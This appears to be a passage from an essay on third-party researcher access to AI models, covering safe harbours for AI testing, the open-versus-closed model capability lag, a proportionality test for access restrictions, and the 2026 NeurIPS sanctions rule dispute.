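| Keeping weights private slows safety research | Reasoning about how researchers work | Predicted |

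*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to study its platforms, and that X ended affordable access to data for academics. But it says only that the fear of losing access "may" make researchers less willing to publish.

A company could measure the deterrent effect by offering legal protection to a random half of the researchers who apply to test its model, then comparing how many flaws each half reports.

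### Safe harbours for testers

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues propose two for AI testing. Under the legal one, an AI company promises not to sue good-faith researchers for hacking or for getting around technical locks. Under the technical one, it promises to keep their accounts open, or to restore them after a fair review.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company lists, report flaws promptly, keep details private for a set time (usually 90 days), and stop testing if they came across other people's data.

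One objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Under the proposal, protection depends on what a person does, and anyone who breaks the rules loses it. This works reasonably well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for preventing harm, because someone may already have got dangerous help from a model before anyone reviews their account. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys. A university that vouched for a dishonest user would be responsible for the misuse.

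They also want someone other than the company to decide what counts as good faith. Their review found that Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves at the time. A researcher can't rely on a promise of protection if the company she criticises can decide afterwards that she didn't act in good faith.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbours in March 2024. OpenAI extended its existing protection to some safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though the scope remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by Klyman, Longpre and four co-authors, still found no major developer with comprehensive protection. That finding relies on the same review of seven companies, so it isn't independent evidence.

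In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that pays outsiders to find security flaws for its clients, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes it as a shared framework that organisations can use to authorise testing. The framework can help only if the organisation running the model adopts it.

Companies also can't waive criminal law. CyberScoop reports that the US Justice Department said in 2022 it wouldn't prosecute good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, but a study of political bias may not count as security research. The US Copyright Office considered but didn't grant an exemption for AI testing, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. A researcher who bypasses a technical lock for a purpose other than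 security may still be breaking the law.

### How long does secrecy protect anything?

Keeping a model's weights secret improves security only briefly if anyone can soon download an equally capable model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

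Other estimates vary with the date and the skill under test:

| Who measured it | What they compared | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, the US testing centre, on GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
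| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The CAISI figures come from comparing release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, roughly matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall. On hacking, it roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so on its tests the lag had shrunk.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so four months could be nearly eight. The post also notes that some results could overstate the gap, because some testers run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade them.

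Based on Epoch's average, someone who steals a closed model on its release day gains about four months over waiting for an open model of similar ability. Stealing it three months before release gains about seven. Rules that keep researchers away from a model for years look excessive by comparison.

But the lag doesn't prove that secrecy is pointless, because Epoch measured it while companies were guarding their weights. If every new model leaked on its first day, the lag would be zero. An average can also hide a sudden jump. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its results don't predict when open models will catch up. A secret training method may also stay valuable for longer than any one model.

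Even a short lead can be useful if defenders get the better model first, because they can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equivalent tool. If defenders need 90 days to find a flaw and get everyone to install the update, a four-month lead leaves about a month to spare. If the same process takes six months at hospitals, attackers have two months to use the flaw.

Some of that lead time is already disappearing, and it helps only if defenders use it quickly. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users, and each attack cost about $1,000.

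### A test for proportionate restrictions

Courts and human-rights bodies often judge a restriction by whether it is proportionate. For research access, the test comes down to four questions:

1. Is there a real risk, beyond what people can already do without this access?
2. Does the restriction reduce that risk?
3. Would a milder restriction work nearly as well?
4. Can the researcher appeal to someone other than the person who refused her?

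The law generally applies such tests to governments. A private company can refuse access for commercial reasons unless a contract or statute requires it to grant access. The test is still a fair way to judge a company that justifies a refusal on safety grounds.

### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 the handbook for that year's NeurIPS, one of the largest academic conferences in AI, appeared to bar researchers at many institutions under US sanctions. Two Tencent researchers declined senior roles in protest, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Tang (2026) reported on 27 March, in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, that the China Association for Science and Technology had accused the conference of politicising research.

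The organisers apologised the same day. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the handbook had linked to a US government search tool that covers far more restrictions than the conference has to follow. It blamed a miscommunication between the NeurIPS Foundation and its lawyers, corrected the link and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal duties.

NeurIPS's revised rule, *Institutional Eligibility*, still bars papers from "Specially Designated Nationals", people and organisations whom the US government has blocked, and from anyone NeurIPS reasonably believes is affiliated with them. NeurIPS says peer review, editing and publishing legally count as services, which it may not provide to them. Institutions on other US sanctions lists can submit papers, and the rule doesn't ban Chinese researchers in general.

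The first version of the rule clearly fails the test. The law didn't require it, and it excluded people because of a mistaken link. The narrower rule is harder to judge, because NeurIPS has to obey US law whether or not the law is proportionate.

Banning sanctioned organisations from submitting papers to a conference does little to keep American research secret, because authors who submit papers share their own knowledge with the reviewers. The ban mostly keeps foreign research out. A stronger justification is that expert comments and a place at a famous conference help a sanctioned organisation improve its work and recruit staff. Denying it those benefits may be a legitimate aim of sanctions, but that isn't a reason to think the papers themselves are dangerous.

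The rule could also cover authors who are only loosely affiliated with a blocked organisation, and the published version mentions no appeal if NeurIPS misjudges an affiliation. The page also attributes the list to the State Department, although the Treasury Department keeps it. Public protest got the first mistake corrected within days, but a single student with a disputed affiliation couldn't count on that much attention.

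### Four requests for access

The same test gives different answers for four things a researcher might ask for:

| Request | Added risk | Mildest restriction that works | What an appeal should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send test prompts to a public chatbot | Low for most topics | Registered accounts, logs and limits on bulk use | Whether she broke the research rules |
| Read activations | Medium | Supervised analysis on the developer's machines | Whether the study needs that much detail |
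| See unpublished results on dangerous abilities | Low for scores, high for working methods | Release by level of detail, with a date for review | Whether a withheld part is still dangerous |
| Receive a copy of the weights | High and permanent | Study of the model without a copy | Whether the alternative allows the study |

A general ban on testing a public chatbot is hard to justify because criminals can ignore the terms of service, while an honest researcher with a university job probably won't. Questions about biological weapons are a reasonable exception, and the company could ask researchers to get approval before such a study begins. Limits on bulk queries are easier to justify because they also make distillation harder. Appeals needn't take much staff time. If 50 suspended researchers appealed in a week and each case took half an hour, the reviewers would need 25 hours.

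Someone could use activations to reconstruct parts of the weights, but a developer that refuses all requests for them fails on the third question, because supervised access is possible. The developer can still turn down a weak proposal or limit how much staff time it spends. If it refuses on security grounds, an independent engineer should be able to see both the request and the objection, and suggest a smaller recording.

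Companies should decide separately whether to withhold each part of an unpublished test result. Security rarely justifies withholding a headline score, but even a well-qualified researcher may not need to see a working method for making a weapon. The company should set a date to review each withheld part, perhaps four months away, since Epoch's estimate of the lag suggests that an open model may be able to produce the same answer by then. The reviewer would have to check the withheld material itself, because an open model's similar score doesn't mean that an attacker could easily find the same method.

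Refusing to give researchers raw weights is the easiest restriction to defend. The LLaMA leak showed that approved access can end in permanent public release, and researchers can do much of the same work without holding a copy. But this defence depends on companies offering other ways to do that work. A company that refuses both a copy and any supervised study of the model's internals restricts research more than protecting the weights requires.

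The security reason for refusing researchers a copy of a model also weakens as the model ages. Once open models have clearly overtaken an old closed model at hacking and biology, releasing the old model would add little to what criminals can already do. The company might still want to keep the design secret from competitors, but it should then give that as its reason.
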